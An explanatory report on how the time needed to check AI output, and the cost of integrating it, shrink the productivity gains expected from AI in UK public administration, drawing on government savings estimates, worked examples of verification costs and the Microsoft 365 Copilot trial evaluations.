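# Verification overhead and the realised productivity of AI in public administration

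## What does AI promise public administration, and how is productivity defined there?

Public administration is the day-to-day work of running a state, such as deciding benefit claims, collecting taxes, issuing licences, answering the public and preparing advice for ministers. Much of it consists of reading, writing and keeping records. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of that quickly and cheaply, and governments expect large savings from handing some of it over. How much of those savings they keep depends heavily on verification overhead and integration cost. Verification overhead is the staff time and money an office spends checking AI output before anyone relies on it. Integration cost is the cost of connecting a tool to existing systems, data, procedures, training and contracts. The realised productivity gain is what remains after these and all other costs, either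 as more or better public service for the same resources or as the same service for fewer.

### The tools

The most familiar tools are writing and meeting assistants built into ordinary office software. They run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to a typed request. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which 20,000 UK civil servants used in a government trial, drafts documents and summarises meetings. Transcription tools turn speech into text and often also write a structured note, for example of a social worker's home visit. Chatbots answer the public in writing or by telephone. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), which is guidance on estimating what a digital project is worth, cites a phone system at Derby City Council that handles 45% of incoming calls and can direct callers to more than 40 departments.

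Document analysis tools sort, search and summarise files. One of them, Redbox, was built by the government's in-house AI team and summarises the papers in ministers' red boxes, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Decision support tools recommend an outcome or flag a case as suspicious, while an official keeps the final say. The framework presents fewer wrong decisions as a hoped-for benefit of automation but acknowledges that there may be more in some cases. Agents, the newest of these tools, take a goal, break it into steps and carry them out across several systems. An agent might open a case file, fetch a record, write to the applicant and update the database. Its work can be harder to check than a draft letter, which the checker sees in full, because a mistake may lie in a step that nobody looked at.

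In practice, civil service managers mostly use AI for simpler tasks than those listed above. The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, surveyed more than 2,000 civil service managers in 2025 and found that nearly two in three had used AI. Nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administration, such as managing meetings, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service*.

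### Four terms and one small office

In a hypothetical office, ten caseworkers decide applications for disabled parking permits. Each costs £40,000 a year and works 1,600 hours. Together they decide 16,000 applications a year, so an average decision takes an hour and costs £25 in pay.

Productivity is output per unit of input, here one decision per staff hour. Measures of output should account for quality, because a wrong refusal that comes back on appeal needs more work. Economists who forecast the effects of AI mostly predict total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Efficiency, for a budget holder, is the cost of providing a given service, here £25 a decision plus software and overheads. A time saving is the number of minutes a task no longer takes. A cashable saving lowers spending or frees money for other uses.

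Each of these can change without the others. Suppose a drafting tool takes six minutes off every decision. Over a year that saves 1,600 hours, which is exactly one post, nominally worth £40,000. If the caseworkers fill the time with email and training, the office still makes 16,000 decisions and pays £400,000 in salaries, and it now pays for software as well. If they use the time to work through a backlog, they can decide nearly 1,800 more applications. Productivity then rises by 11% and the pay cost of a decision falls to £22.50, but the budget stays the same. The office saves cash only if the manager reduces posts, for example by leaving a retiring caseworker's job empty.

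Productivity can also rise without saving time, as when caseworkers still take an hour over each file but make fewer wrong refusals. An expensive enough tool could raise both the number of decisions per hour and the cost of each decision. Efficiency can improve while productivity stays the same. The average digital contractor costs the British public sector £182,000 a year and the average permanent equivalent £61,000, so a department that replaces contractors with permanent staff may get the same work from the same hours for about a third of the money. A manager who cuts a post without introducing a new tool makes a cashable saving even if the queue for permits grows.

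Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, told Verdict, a technology news site, "Time saved is added value. It is not a saving." He argued that saved time becomes a saving only when a restructuring removes staff, which is much harder than buying software. An office can also save by hiring fewer contractors or leaving vacancies unfilled, but some part of its budget has to shrink.

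### The £45bn estimate

In January 2025, the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) reported that full digitisation of public services could bring over £45bn a year in "unrealised savings and productivity benefits", or 4–7% of public spending. The phrase covers both money that leaves a budget and time that staff use for something else. Asked how much of the total was cashable, ministers said only that a "sizable proportion" should be, in a written parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). The same answer splits the total into £36bn from automating routine tasks, £4bn from moving services online and £6bn from reducing fraud. These add up to £46bn, presumably because of rounding.

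Descriptions of the £45bn figure have become more careful. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke of a "£45bn jackpot" when he presented Humphrey, a package of AI tools for civil servants, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive*. By May 2026 the wording had changed from "over £45bn" to "up to £45bn", including up to £36bn from simplifying and automating delivery. The minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra then called it "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving", in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026).

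The £36bn figure came from an internal analysis by the Central Digital and Data Office, which then oversaw digital work across government. The analysis covered central government, the National Health Service and the police, and officials scaled the result up to the whole public sector. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, the government regarded £36bn as the cautious end of a range up to £72bn, and it set no date for either. Laura Gilbert, a former head of AI in government, told a parliamentary committee that the method was "perfectly good" and also "a guess".

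The analysts estimated that routine work takes up 62% of working time for administrative assistants, 48% for executive officers and none for the senior civil service. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reported these figures, which come from Department for Science, Innovation and Technology documents that Politico obtained through a freedom of information request. According to the department's method note, which Verdict quoted, the analysts did not assess whether existing AI could do the tasks, so the figures do not show how much of the work could be automated.

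### From a job advert to a savings figure

A newer official calculation, *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025), is public in full, so readers can follow every step. The researchers, most of whom worked in the Government Digital Service, used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, to break 193,497 civil service job adverts from 2019 to 2024 into about 1.5 million tasks. The model also scored each task's "exposure" to AI from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated 0.7 or more as high.

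Adverts do not show how long each task takes, so the researchers assumed that employers list the most time-consuming tasks first, and gave each task three-quarters of the weight of the one above it. Task $t$ then takes a share $D_t = 0.75^{t-1} / \sum_k 0.75^{k-1}$ of the working week. The shares of the high-exposure tasks add up to $H$, the part of the job that AI could take over. If $H$ is 80% or more, the whole salary $S$ counts as a cost reduction. Below that, the gain is $H \times S$ and counts as productivity.

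The researchers' worked example is a post in visa processing with a salary cost of £38,680.

| Task in the advert | Exposure score | Share of time | Share of salary | Counted as gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing visit visa applications | 0.80 | 30% | £11,604 | Yes |
| Remote printing for casework | 0.90 | 23% | £8,896 | Yes |
| Complex visa applications | 0.60 | 17% | £6,575 | No |
| Introducing new services | 0.40 | 13% | £5,028 | No |
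| Managing organisational change | 0.30 | 10% | £3,868 | No |
| Staff development agenda | 0.20 | 7% | £2,707 | No |

The top two rows give a gain of £20,500 a year. If the researchers had divided the time evenly among the six tasks, the gain for the same post would have been about £12,900, although they found that equal weighting makes little difference to the total for the whole civil service. They also treat a task that scores 0.8 as if AI did all of it, and count no time for the person responsible.

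Finally, they weighted the sample to match all 516,150 full-time equivalent posts in the civil service. This gave estimates of £1.1bn in cost reductions, from about 34,000 posts that AI could replace, and £5.2bn in productivity gains, from 5.2 million hours a week that it could free in 392,000 other posts. The government now quotes the £6.3bn total in its benefits framework, but omits "per week" from the 5.2 million hours. The framework also includes an older estimate of £23.7bn for health, education and the police.

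Nobody in this procedure timed a civil servant doing a task with and without AI. *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, a 2024 paper from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, starts from transactions instead of jobs. It counts 143 million complex, repetitive transactions a year between central government and citizens and rates 84% of them highly automatable. Saving one minute on each transaction would free about 2.4 million hours a year, less than half of what Ledingham and colleagues expect to be saved in a single week. The minute is only an illustration and the two papers cover different work, but the gap gives some idea of how much such estimates depend on the assumed saving per task.

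The formula $H \times S$ leaves out costs, including licences, training, security, maintenance and integration. Integration costs may be large. In 2024 about 28% of central government's systems were "legacy" technology, which roughly means obsolete, unsupported or too risky. *AI can unlock productivity in public services* (ai@cam, 2025) describes organising, linking and protecting data for AI as time-intensive work in itself. Ministers have said that they do not yet know what implementation will cost. In March 2026 Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts, wrote to the Cabinet Office's most senior official to ask how the government had allowed for these costs (*AI efficiencies*, House of Commons, 2026).

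Some of this is defensible, because a business case lists costs such as licences separately from benefits. Ledingham and colleagues also left out employers' pension and national insurance contributions, worth up to 40% of salary, and they note that job adverts tend to omit the dull administrative tasks that AI might do best. Both omissions make their estimate too low. Leaving out checking time is harder to justify, because it reduces the benefit itself. No supplier invoices for it, so a business case can easily miss it in both the costs and the benefits.

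Their own results suggest how much time checking AI could take. In one test they had the language model invent new tasks for redesigned jobs, and the share of time spent on risk management rose from 9% to over 21%, largely because the new tasks included verifying AI output and overseeing its use. In a 37-hour week, that increase is nearly four and a half hours. The researchers think this is an overestimate, since central teams would take on some of the work. Still, their headline figure values the freed hours at full salary, whether or not staff spend them checking AI.

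### From a faster task to a statistic

Several steps separate a faster task from a better-run state, and the gain can shrink or vanish at each. In the permit office, the drafting tool's six minutes per decision are a gross time saving, meaning the time the task would have taken without AI minus the time it takes to produce the AI output. The net time saving is what remains after checking, repair, unused drafts and any extra work the tool creates. If a caseworker needs four minutes to check each letter against the file, the net saving is two minutes per decision, and the year's saving falls from 1,600 hours to about 530.

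Staff then have to use those hours productively. Spread over ten people, the time comes to just over an hour a week each, in two-minute pieces. Staff may have a less hurried day, which is good but does not increase the number of applications decided. New work may also fill the time. Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government expects some "rebound effect", in which making work easier creates more demand for it.

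Next, the redeployed time has to lower a cost or improve a service. A third of a post is hard to cut, and more decisions help only if applications are waiting and the people who print the permits can keep up. The 530 hours are worth about £13,300 in pay. Copilot's list price in 2025 was £277.20 per user a year, so ten licences would cost about a fifth of that, before any training or integration costs. Savings in one part of an organisation can also become spending in another. In the benefits framework, officials report that an AI system at Citizens Advice Scotland, an advice charity, cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and let advisers move from the contact centre to the front line. If the advisers' salaries moved with them, the charity as a whole saved less than the reported cut.

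The last step is measurement. Most public services have no market price, so statisticians often count activities such as cases closed, which may miss a clearer letter or a fairer decision. According to HTN's *Roadmap for modern digital government sets out key aims* (2026), the government will start measuring progress towards the £45bn by tracking the digital efficiencies that central departments have identified themselves. The permit office could truthfully report 1,600 hours saved in that return, and 16,000 decisions by the same ten people in the next.

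## How do checking and correction reduce the time that AI saves?

Suppose the permit office buys a more ambitious tool, one that prepares the whole decision. A caseworker needs 60 minutes to decide an application by hand and 5 minutes to give the tool the file and its instructions, so the gross time saving is 55 minutes. The caseworker then spends 15 minutes checking the draft. In 30% of cases the check turns up a fault that takes 30 minutes to repair. In another 1% an error gets past the check, and the office later spends 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, on the complaint, the appeal and a fresh decision. These are made-up numbers, but the sum has the same form in any office:

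$$S = H - (P + V + rR + uC)$$

The net time saving per application is $S = H - (P + V + rR + uC)$, where $H$ is the time the work takes by hand, $P$ the prompting time, $V$ the checking time, $r$ the chance of a repair, $R$ the time a repair takes, $u$ the chance of an undetected error and $C$ the staff time that error takes up. For an application that takes 60 minutes by hand, prompting takes 5 minutes and checking 15, while repairs and undetected errors add an average of 9 and 12. The net saving is therefore 19 minutes, about a third of the 55 minutes saved if only prompting time is subtracted. Over 16,000 applications a year, the gross saving equals about nine posts and the net saving about three.

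Correction time is easy to miss because 99 cases in 100 need no extra work. The hundredth takes 20 hours, an average of 12 minutes across all 100 cases, and most of that work falls to whoever handles appeals. A caseworker timing their own work would therefore accurately report a saving of 31 minutes, without counting most of the correction time.

| Term | In the example | Net saving if it doubles | Net saving is zero at |
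|---|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 60 min | 79 min | 41 min |
| Prompting time | 5 min | 14 min | 24 min |
| Checking time | 15 min | 4 min | 34 min |
| Chance of repair | 30% | 10 min | 93% |
| Repair time | 30 min | 10 min | 93 min |
| Chance of undetected error | 1% | 7 min | 2.6% |
| Cost of undetected error | 1,200 min | 7 min | 3,100 min |

If the repair rate tripled, staff would be furious, but the tool would still be just worth using. It would stop being worth using if the undetected error rate rose from 1% to 2.6%. That is about one more wrong decision in every 60, which staff might not notice.

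The sum so far assumes that caseworkers working by hand make no errors that take time to fix. If they also make such errors in 1% of cases, the last term cancels out and the tool saves 31 minutes. If they make them in 2%, it saves 43. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) therefore counts only the extra errors that come with a tool, and calculates how long each can take to fix before the tool stops saving time. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. He applies the same test to an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave management consultants a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who used the model after some training in prompting took 26 minutes, against 38 for those without the model, but 60% of them got the answer right,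 against 84.5%. The model saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

### How long to check

The terms depend on each other, because a longer check finds more faults. Lijo borrows a formula from naval search theory: the chance of finding an existing fault within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find one. In the permit office, 31% of drafts contain a fault before checking and 1% still do after a 15-minute check, so $\kappa$ is about 4.4 minutes. If every missed fault takes up 1,200 minutes, the formula gives these results.

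| Checking time | Undetected errors | Saving on the clock | Net time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 9.9% | 44 min | −75 min |
| 10 min | 3.1% | 37 min | −1 min |
| 15 min | 1.0% | 31 min | 19 min |
| 19 min | 0.4% | 27 min | 22 min |
| 25 min | 0.1% | 21 min | 20 min |

A caseworker who cuts the check from 15 minutes to 10 appears faster but loses the whole time saving. The best check in this example takes a little over 19 minutes. A caseworker who believes the tool is ten times more reliable than it is will lose about 29 minutes a case compared with the best possible result, while one who believes it is ten times less reliable will lose about 6. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes the larger loss more likely.

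Under the formula, a better model can save more time without reducing undetected errors. If the share of faulty drafts fell from 31% to 3.1%, the best check would shrink from 19 minutes to 9 and the net saving would rise from 22 minutes to about 40. But the undetected error rate would stay at 0.4%, because a sensible checker would check less. Quality improves only when the tool's own error rate drops below 0.4%, and from then on checking is not worth the time. The constant 0.4% depends on the assumed shape of the search. With other shapes, the rate changes as the tool improves, though over-trust still never makes the work slower or better.

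*GDPval* (2025), a set of professional assignments on which OpenAI compares its models with human experts, allows the same calculation on real tasks. OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly a hundred times faster than the experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task unaided and 109 to review a draft, while GPT-5 needed 4.5 to produce one. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once per task and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average saving is about 44 minutes out of 404. Newer models win more often, but Lijo points out that even a flawless model could make this workflow at most about 3.7 times faster if someone still spent 109 minutes reviewing each output.

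### Why some checks cost almost as much as the work

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), a paper about scientific publishing, divides checking into three steps: finding the claims in a text, locating the evidence for each one and testing whether the evidence supports it. These steps also fit office work well. When a table contains a wrong total, the claim and its evidence are in the same column, and a spreadsheet can do the test. A caseworker who has just interviewed an applicant already knows the evidence for the decision letter, so she would learn nothing new by writing it herself and can check a draft in a few minutes.

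A summary is much harder to check when nobody has read the documents. Suppose an official has to brief a minister on a bundle that takes 200 minutes to read, and the briefing takes another 40 minutes to write. A language model drafts the briefing in a minute. The official can catch invented claims by looking up each sentence in the bundle, but she can find omissions only by reading the whole bundle. If she checks the draft fully, the model saves her at most the 40 minutes of writing. She can save more only by accepting the risk of an omission, which may be reasonable for a routine bundle.

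Legal and professional judgements are slow to check for another reason. To check whether an applicant's difficulty in walking is severe enough for a permit, the caseworker has to weigh the medical evidence herself, so she ends up doing the assessment anyway. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms buy AI services, describes such work as hard to verify because, even after someone has used it, only an expert may be able to tell whether it is correct.

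In the blog post *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) lists sudoku solutions, formal mathematical proofs and software that passes a given test as easy to check, but whether software does what its buyer wanted as hard to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also considers how new the task is. For routine work with an automatic test, human effort stays roughly constant however much the AI produces. Standard reports are routine but have no such test, so a person must review each one, and the effort grows with the number of reports. Much government writing resembles these standard reports.

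The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in the Taipei Times (2026), explains two well-known results by how easy the AI's output is to check. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14% on standardised queries, where a good answer is easy to recognise. Experienced programmers working on their own software took about 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

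Offices can reduce the time needed for checking by changing the draft. If the permit tool attached the relevant page of the file to every claim, and this halved the time needed to find a fault, the best length for a check would fall from 19 minutes to 11 and the net saving would rise from 22 minutes to 32. Undetected errors would also fall by half, which a more accurate model alone would not achieve.

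### Ways of checking

Few offices need to read everything with the same care. The table compares the options for the permit office's 16,000 cases.

| Method | Staff time a year | What it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check, 15 minutes a case | 4,000 hours | Most faults in every case | Cost grows with output |
| Risk tiers: 15 minutes for a fifth of cases, 3 for the rest | 1,440 hours | Most faults in cases the office expects to go wrong | Errors in cases it sorted as safe |
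| Software rules | Very little after set-up | Breaches of any rule that someone has written down | Blind to everything else |
| Second AI model | Only the cases it flags | Many faults, including some in free text | Faults that both models share |
| Random sample of 300 | 75 hours | The error rate | Leaves errors in the other 15,700 cases |

Under risk tiers, lighter checks save 12 minutes on each low-risk case. If an error takes 1,200 minutes to sort out, they save time overall only if they let through less than one extra error per hundred of those cases. Offices can raise that limit by sorting cases according to the harm an error would do. If the low tier contains only approvals, and a wrong approval takes 200 minutes to sort out, the limit rises to six extra errors per hundred.

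Where software rules apply, they take less work than other checks. A program can confirm that dates agree, that a total adds up or that a letter cites a regulation that exists. Someone has to write and maintain the rules, which is part of the work of integrating the AI system.

### Two models, one mistake

A second model can read free text, and it costs pennies. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each judge the same 1,000 false statements, and one accepts 10% of them and the other 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept about five statements. If the better model's mistakes are all among the other's, both accept 50. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share that both accept, which simplifies to

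$$ab + \rho\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. Across pairs of 15 freely downloadable models, they found a correlation of about 0.25 in the models' written answers. In the example that lets through about 21 statements, four times as many as unrelated mistakes would.

Buying the second model from another company does little to stop both models from accepting the same false statement. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements directly from their internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But different-family pairs still both accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another way of reading the activity their share was slightly higher than that of same-family pairs.

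Having more models check the work does not solve this either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost always have been right. Part of the shortfall comes from ambiguous sentences that also divide human readers, but a law exam with fixed answers gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

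Models probably tend to make the same plausible mistakes because developers train them on much the same text by similar methods. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In an office, both models may also make the same mistake because the case file they read contains an out-of-date form.

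A model that checks another model's work does much better when it can look things up. Lijo planted errors in briefs of company figures written by one Claude model and had another check them, with access to the original accounts. When the true error rate was 10% or more and the reviewer was told the rate, it looked up every figure and let no error through. When it was told that 3% of drafts were faulty but the true rate was 30%, it mostly looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. So an office that sets up an automatic reviewer has to know how often the drafts are wrong.

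### An office's own error rate

The quickest way to estimate the error rate is to check a random sample thoroughly. If a proportion $q$ of cases is wrong, the chance that 300 randomly drawn cases are all correct is $(1-q)^{300}$. At $q$ = 1% that chance is just under 5%, so an office that finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the sample size. An office therefore needs 3,000 correct cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 115 to show that it is below 2.6%, the rate at which the permit tool stops saving time. If one of the 300 cases is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

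The rule holds only if the auditors find every error in the sample. If they miss half, 300 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below 2%. A clean sample is also weak evidence about small groups. If one applicant in a hundred has a rare condition that the tool handles badly, a sample of 300 contains about three such cases. The result applies only to the tool as it was when sampled, so the auditors need to draw another sample when the model version or application form changes.

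Published test scores cannot replace this. A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so it depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a tool gets 98% of routine renewals right and 80% of cases with contested medical evidence. On a benchmark that is 90% renewals and 10% contested cases, it scores 96.2%. If the permit office handles most renewals by hand, and 70% of the cases it sends to the tool are contested, the tool will be right 85.4% of the time. Its error rate will be nearly four times the rate on the benchmark.

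*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect a difference in this direction. In the model, an AI system is reliable near the things it knows and unreliable in the gaps between them. A user's task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, just as a passenger who arrives at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long interval between buses. Training on more data raises overall reliability but does not remove the unevenness.

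Benchmarks for government work are scarce. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) screened more than 1,300 papers on tests for AI agents. They found no benchmark that had realistic tasks, linked as in a real process and specific to the public sector, and also reported cost and fairness as well as accuracy. About 21% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness. Even a perfect benchmark would score only the tool, whereas the undetected error rate depends just as much on who checks the drafts and how long they take.

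### Is human checking the scarce input?

Some economists now think that the supply of human checking will limit how much AI adds to output. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that an organisation can safely hand a task to AI when using AI costs less than the wage it would otherwise pay, and having a person verify the result costs less than it is willing to spend on checking. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of using AI, but the cost of verification depends on how long mistakes take to show and how experienced the checkers are, and neither changes quickly. As AI output grows, organisations have to move from checking everything to checking samples.

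They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because an organisation may gain by automating them anyway while other people bear the damage. They also expect checkers to become less experienced. People learn to spot bad decisions by making decisions, so a permit office that gives all its routine cases to a tool may, in ten years, have checkers who have never decided one.

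Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, consider a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker bears the effort of checking, while the institution bears much of the harm from failures, so even a rational worker may check less than the employer would want. Small differences in skill can also change the choice abruptly, so two caseworkers who are almost equally good at spotting errors may end up at opposite extremes. A better tool can even leave the institution worse off if it leads some workers to stop checking.

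Other work suggests that the time spent on checking can fall. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a person who can let AI run several steps in a row and check only the final result. If a check takes $t$ minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the expected time is $t / (q_1 q_2 \cdots)$, since the worker repeats the whole run until it succeeds. In one example, three steps take 35.4 units of time when each is assigned to the person or the AI, whichever is faster, and 15.6 as a single AI run, although the AI is bad at the middle step and the run succeeds only about one time in four. Better AI models make longer runs worthwhile, so one check covers more work.

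A single check at the end works only if it catches mistakes from every earlier step. A reviewer may notice a broken calculation in a report, but a polite and correctly written permit letter looks the same whether or not the agent opened the right applicant's record.

Cunningham goes further and predicts that documents will arrive with checklists that other models have completed, confirming, for example, that a legal memo's citations are accurate or that an insurance decision fits close precedents. He suspects that language models may be better at checking documents than at writing them. *Redrawing the AI Map* similarly suggests that where checking takes a lot of effort only because nobody has built the tools for it, it should take less once somebody does.

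The evidence favours this reply where the correct answer is in a record that a machine can read. In Lijo's test, the small Claude model that wrote the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. A second model's review added cost and time without correcting anything. Renewals that depend on a date and an address may already meet this condition, but contested medical evidence does not, because the two sides disagree about what the record means. Errors that the models share matter most in those cases.

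Having more material to check could also offset some of the time saved. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, says that more capable models help people verify but also produce more material for them to verify. If the permit tool writes a five-page justification where a caseworker used to write one paragraph, the whole case may take longer to check even if each page takes half as long.

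## What did government trials of office assistants find?

In the autumn of 2024, 20,000 UK civil servants in 12 organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Like most government evidence on office assistants, the trial relied on staff estimates of their own savings and did not measure how long they spent checking the output.

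### Twenty-six minutes a day

That figure comes from a survey, not from timed work. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from options that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts replaced each answer with the middle of its range, counted the top option as 60 minutes and took the average. The published list of survey topics does not include checking. A user who remembered how fast a draft appeared but forgot the time spent correcting it would have reported a gross time saving as if it were a net one.

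About 36% of licence holders replied, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while usage data suggest that about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the non-respondents saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes.

Time savings varied by user and task. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day. Users estimated that they saved 24 minutes drafting documents, 19 making presentations and 9 scheduling meetings.

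The Copilot trial had no comparison group, so it could not show whether users finished more work than similar colleagues, although ministers said in a written statement that it had used "a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025). The Government Digital Service also acknowledged that it could not establish how staff had spent the time they saved. A separate trial of AI assistants for government programmers found a larger saving of 56 minutes a day, but Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* noted the evaluators' warning that optimism might have inflated participants' answers.

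### Subtracting the work nobody needed

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, also ran its own evaluation. It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week in November 2024, licence holders kept a diary of every task they did with Copilot. They recorded how long each task took, how long they thought it would have taken by hand, whether they used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), draws on 300 diaries covering 1,424 tasks.

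The analysts used the last two answers to correct the savings. For example, an official might take an hour and a half to make slides with Copilot that she believes would take two hours by hand, so the reported saving is half an hour. If she throws the slides away, or uses them but would never have made any without Copilot, the analysts instead count a loss of the hour and a half she spent.

| Task | Diary entries | Hours saved, as reported | After removing unused output | After also removing extra tasks |
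|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
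| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The time saved on drafting hardly changes, because staff had to write those documents anyway and mostly used what Copilot gave them. The saving on data analysis falls from 2.0 hours to 0.6, mainly because staff ran analyses they would otherwise have skipped. For images, a saving of 1.5 hours becomes a loss of 0.5 hours.

Multiplying each average by its number of entries gives a rough total. Staff reported saving about 1,390 hours across the 15 types of task that the department adjusted. Subtracting about 230 hours for unused output and 560 for extra tasks leaves about 600, or 43% of the original claim. That is two hours a week for each person who returned a diary, or about 24 minutes a working day, compared with about 56 minutes before the adjustments. The adjusted figure is close to the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey, but the match may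 be a coincidence, since that survey asked for a single overall estimate and left people to decide what to subtract.

The adjustment gives extra tasks no value, which is severe, because a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted may be worth having. The reported figures instead count as saved all the time it would have taken to write the summary by hand. If the extra tasks were worth that much, the saving would be about 1,160 hours instead of 600. An office that wants a realised productivity gain would have to decide what those tasks are worth, and the diaries don't record that.

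The diaries also over-represent enthusiasts. Volunteers returned 82% of them, which implies that about 35% of volunteers took part, compared with about 18% of randomly chosen staff. The department considered the respondents representative, partly because the two groups were equally satisfied with Copilot, but it did not publish a test of whether both groups saved the same amount of time.

### Eleven people on a video call

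To check the diaries, the department's researchers watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. One group analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the result on a slide. The other compared two reports in a written summary and then wrote a short email about it. A second researcher, who did not know who had used Copilot, scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Quality with Copilot | Quality without |
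|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Copilot users made their slides almost eight minutes faster but took more than four minutes longer in Excel. They saved about three minutes across the two tasks, and their work was much less accurate. A manager who received such a slide would need far more than three minutes to correct it.

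The report summaries went much better. Copilot users finished 29 minutes sooner and scored higher for accuracy. They took under 13 minutes, so they presumably did not read both reports closely and relied on Copilot to include everything important.

These comparisons rest on three Copilot users per task and two or three people without it, so one slow reader could account for much of the 29-minute gap. The department advises caution, but it concluded that the observed sessions showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias in the diaries was small. That conclusion is generous, since Excel users saved 0.6 hours per task in the diaries but lost time under observation, and the email saving fell from about 12 minutes in the diaries to 13 seconds under observation. Some of the difference may arise because diary keepers used Copilot for tasks they thought would suit it, while the researchers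 set the observed tasks.

### Less checking, or better drafts?

The department also asked diary keepers whether they spent more or less time on quality assurance than they would have without Copilot. They reported spending less in 51% of entries for emails, 48% for meeting summaries and 45% for checks on their own writing. Reports of more checking were more common for slides and code, at about 30% of entries.

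A shorter check may mean that the draft needed fewer corrections or that the user trusted it too much. The diary data cannot show which, and one answer option combined "not comparable" with "did not quality assure". In interviews, some staff said they might not review an output thoroughly if they did not plan to share it.

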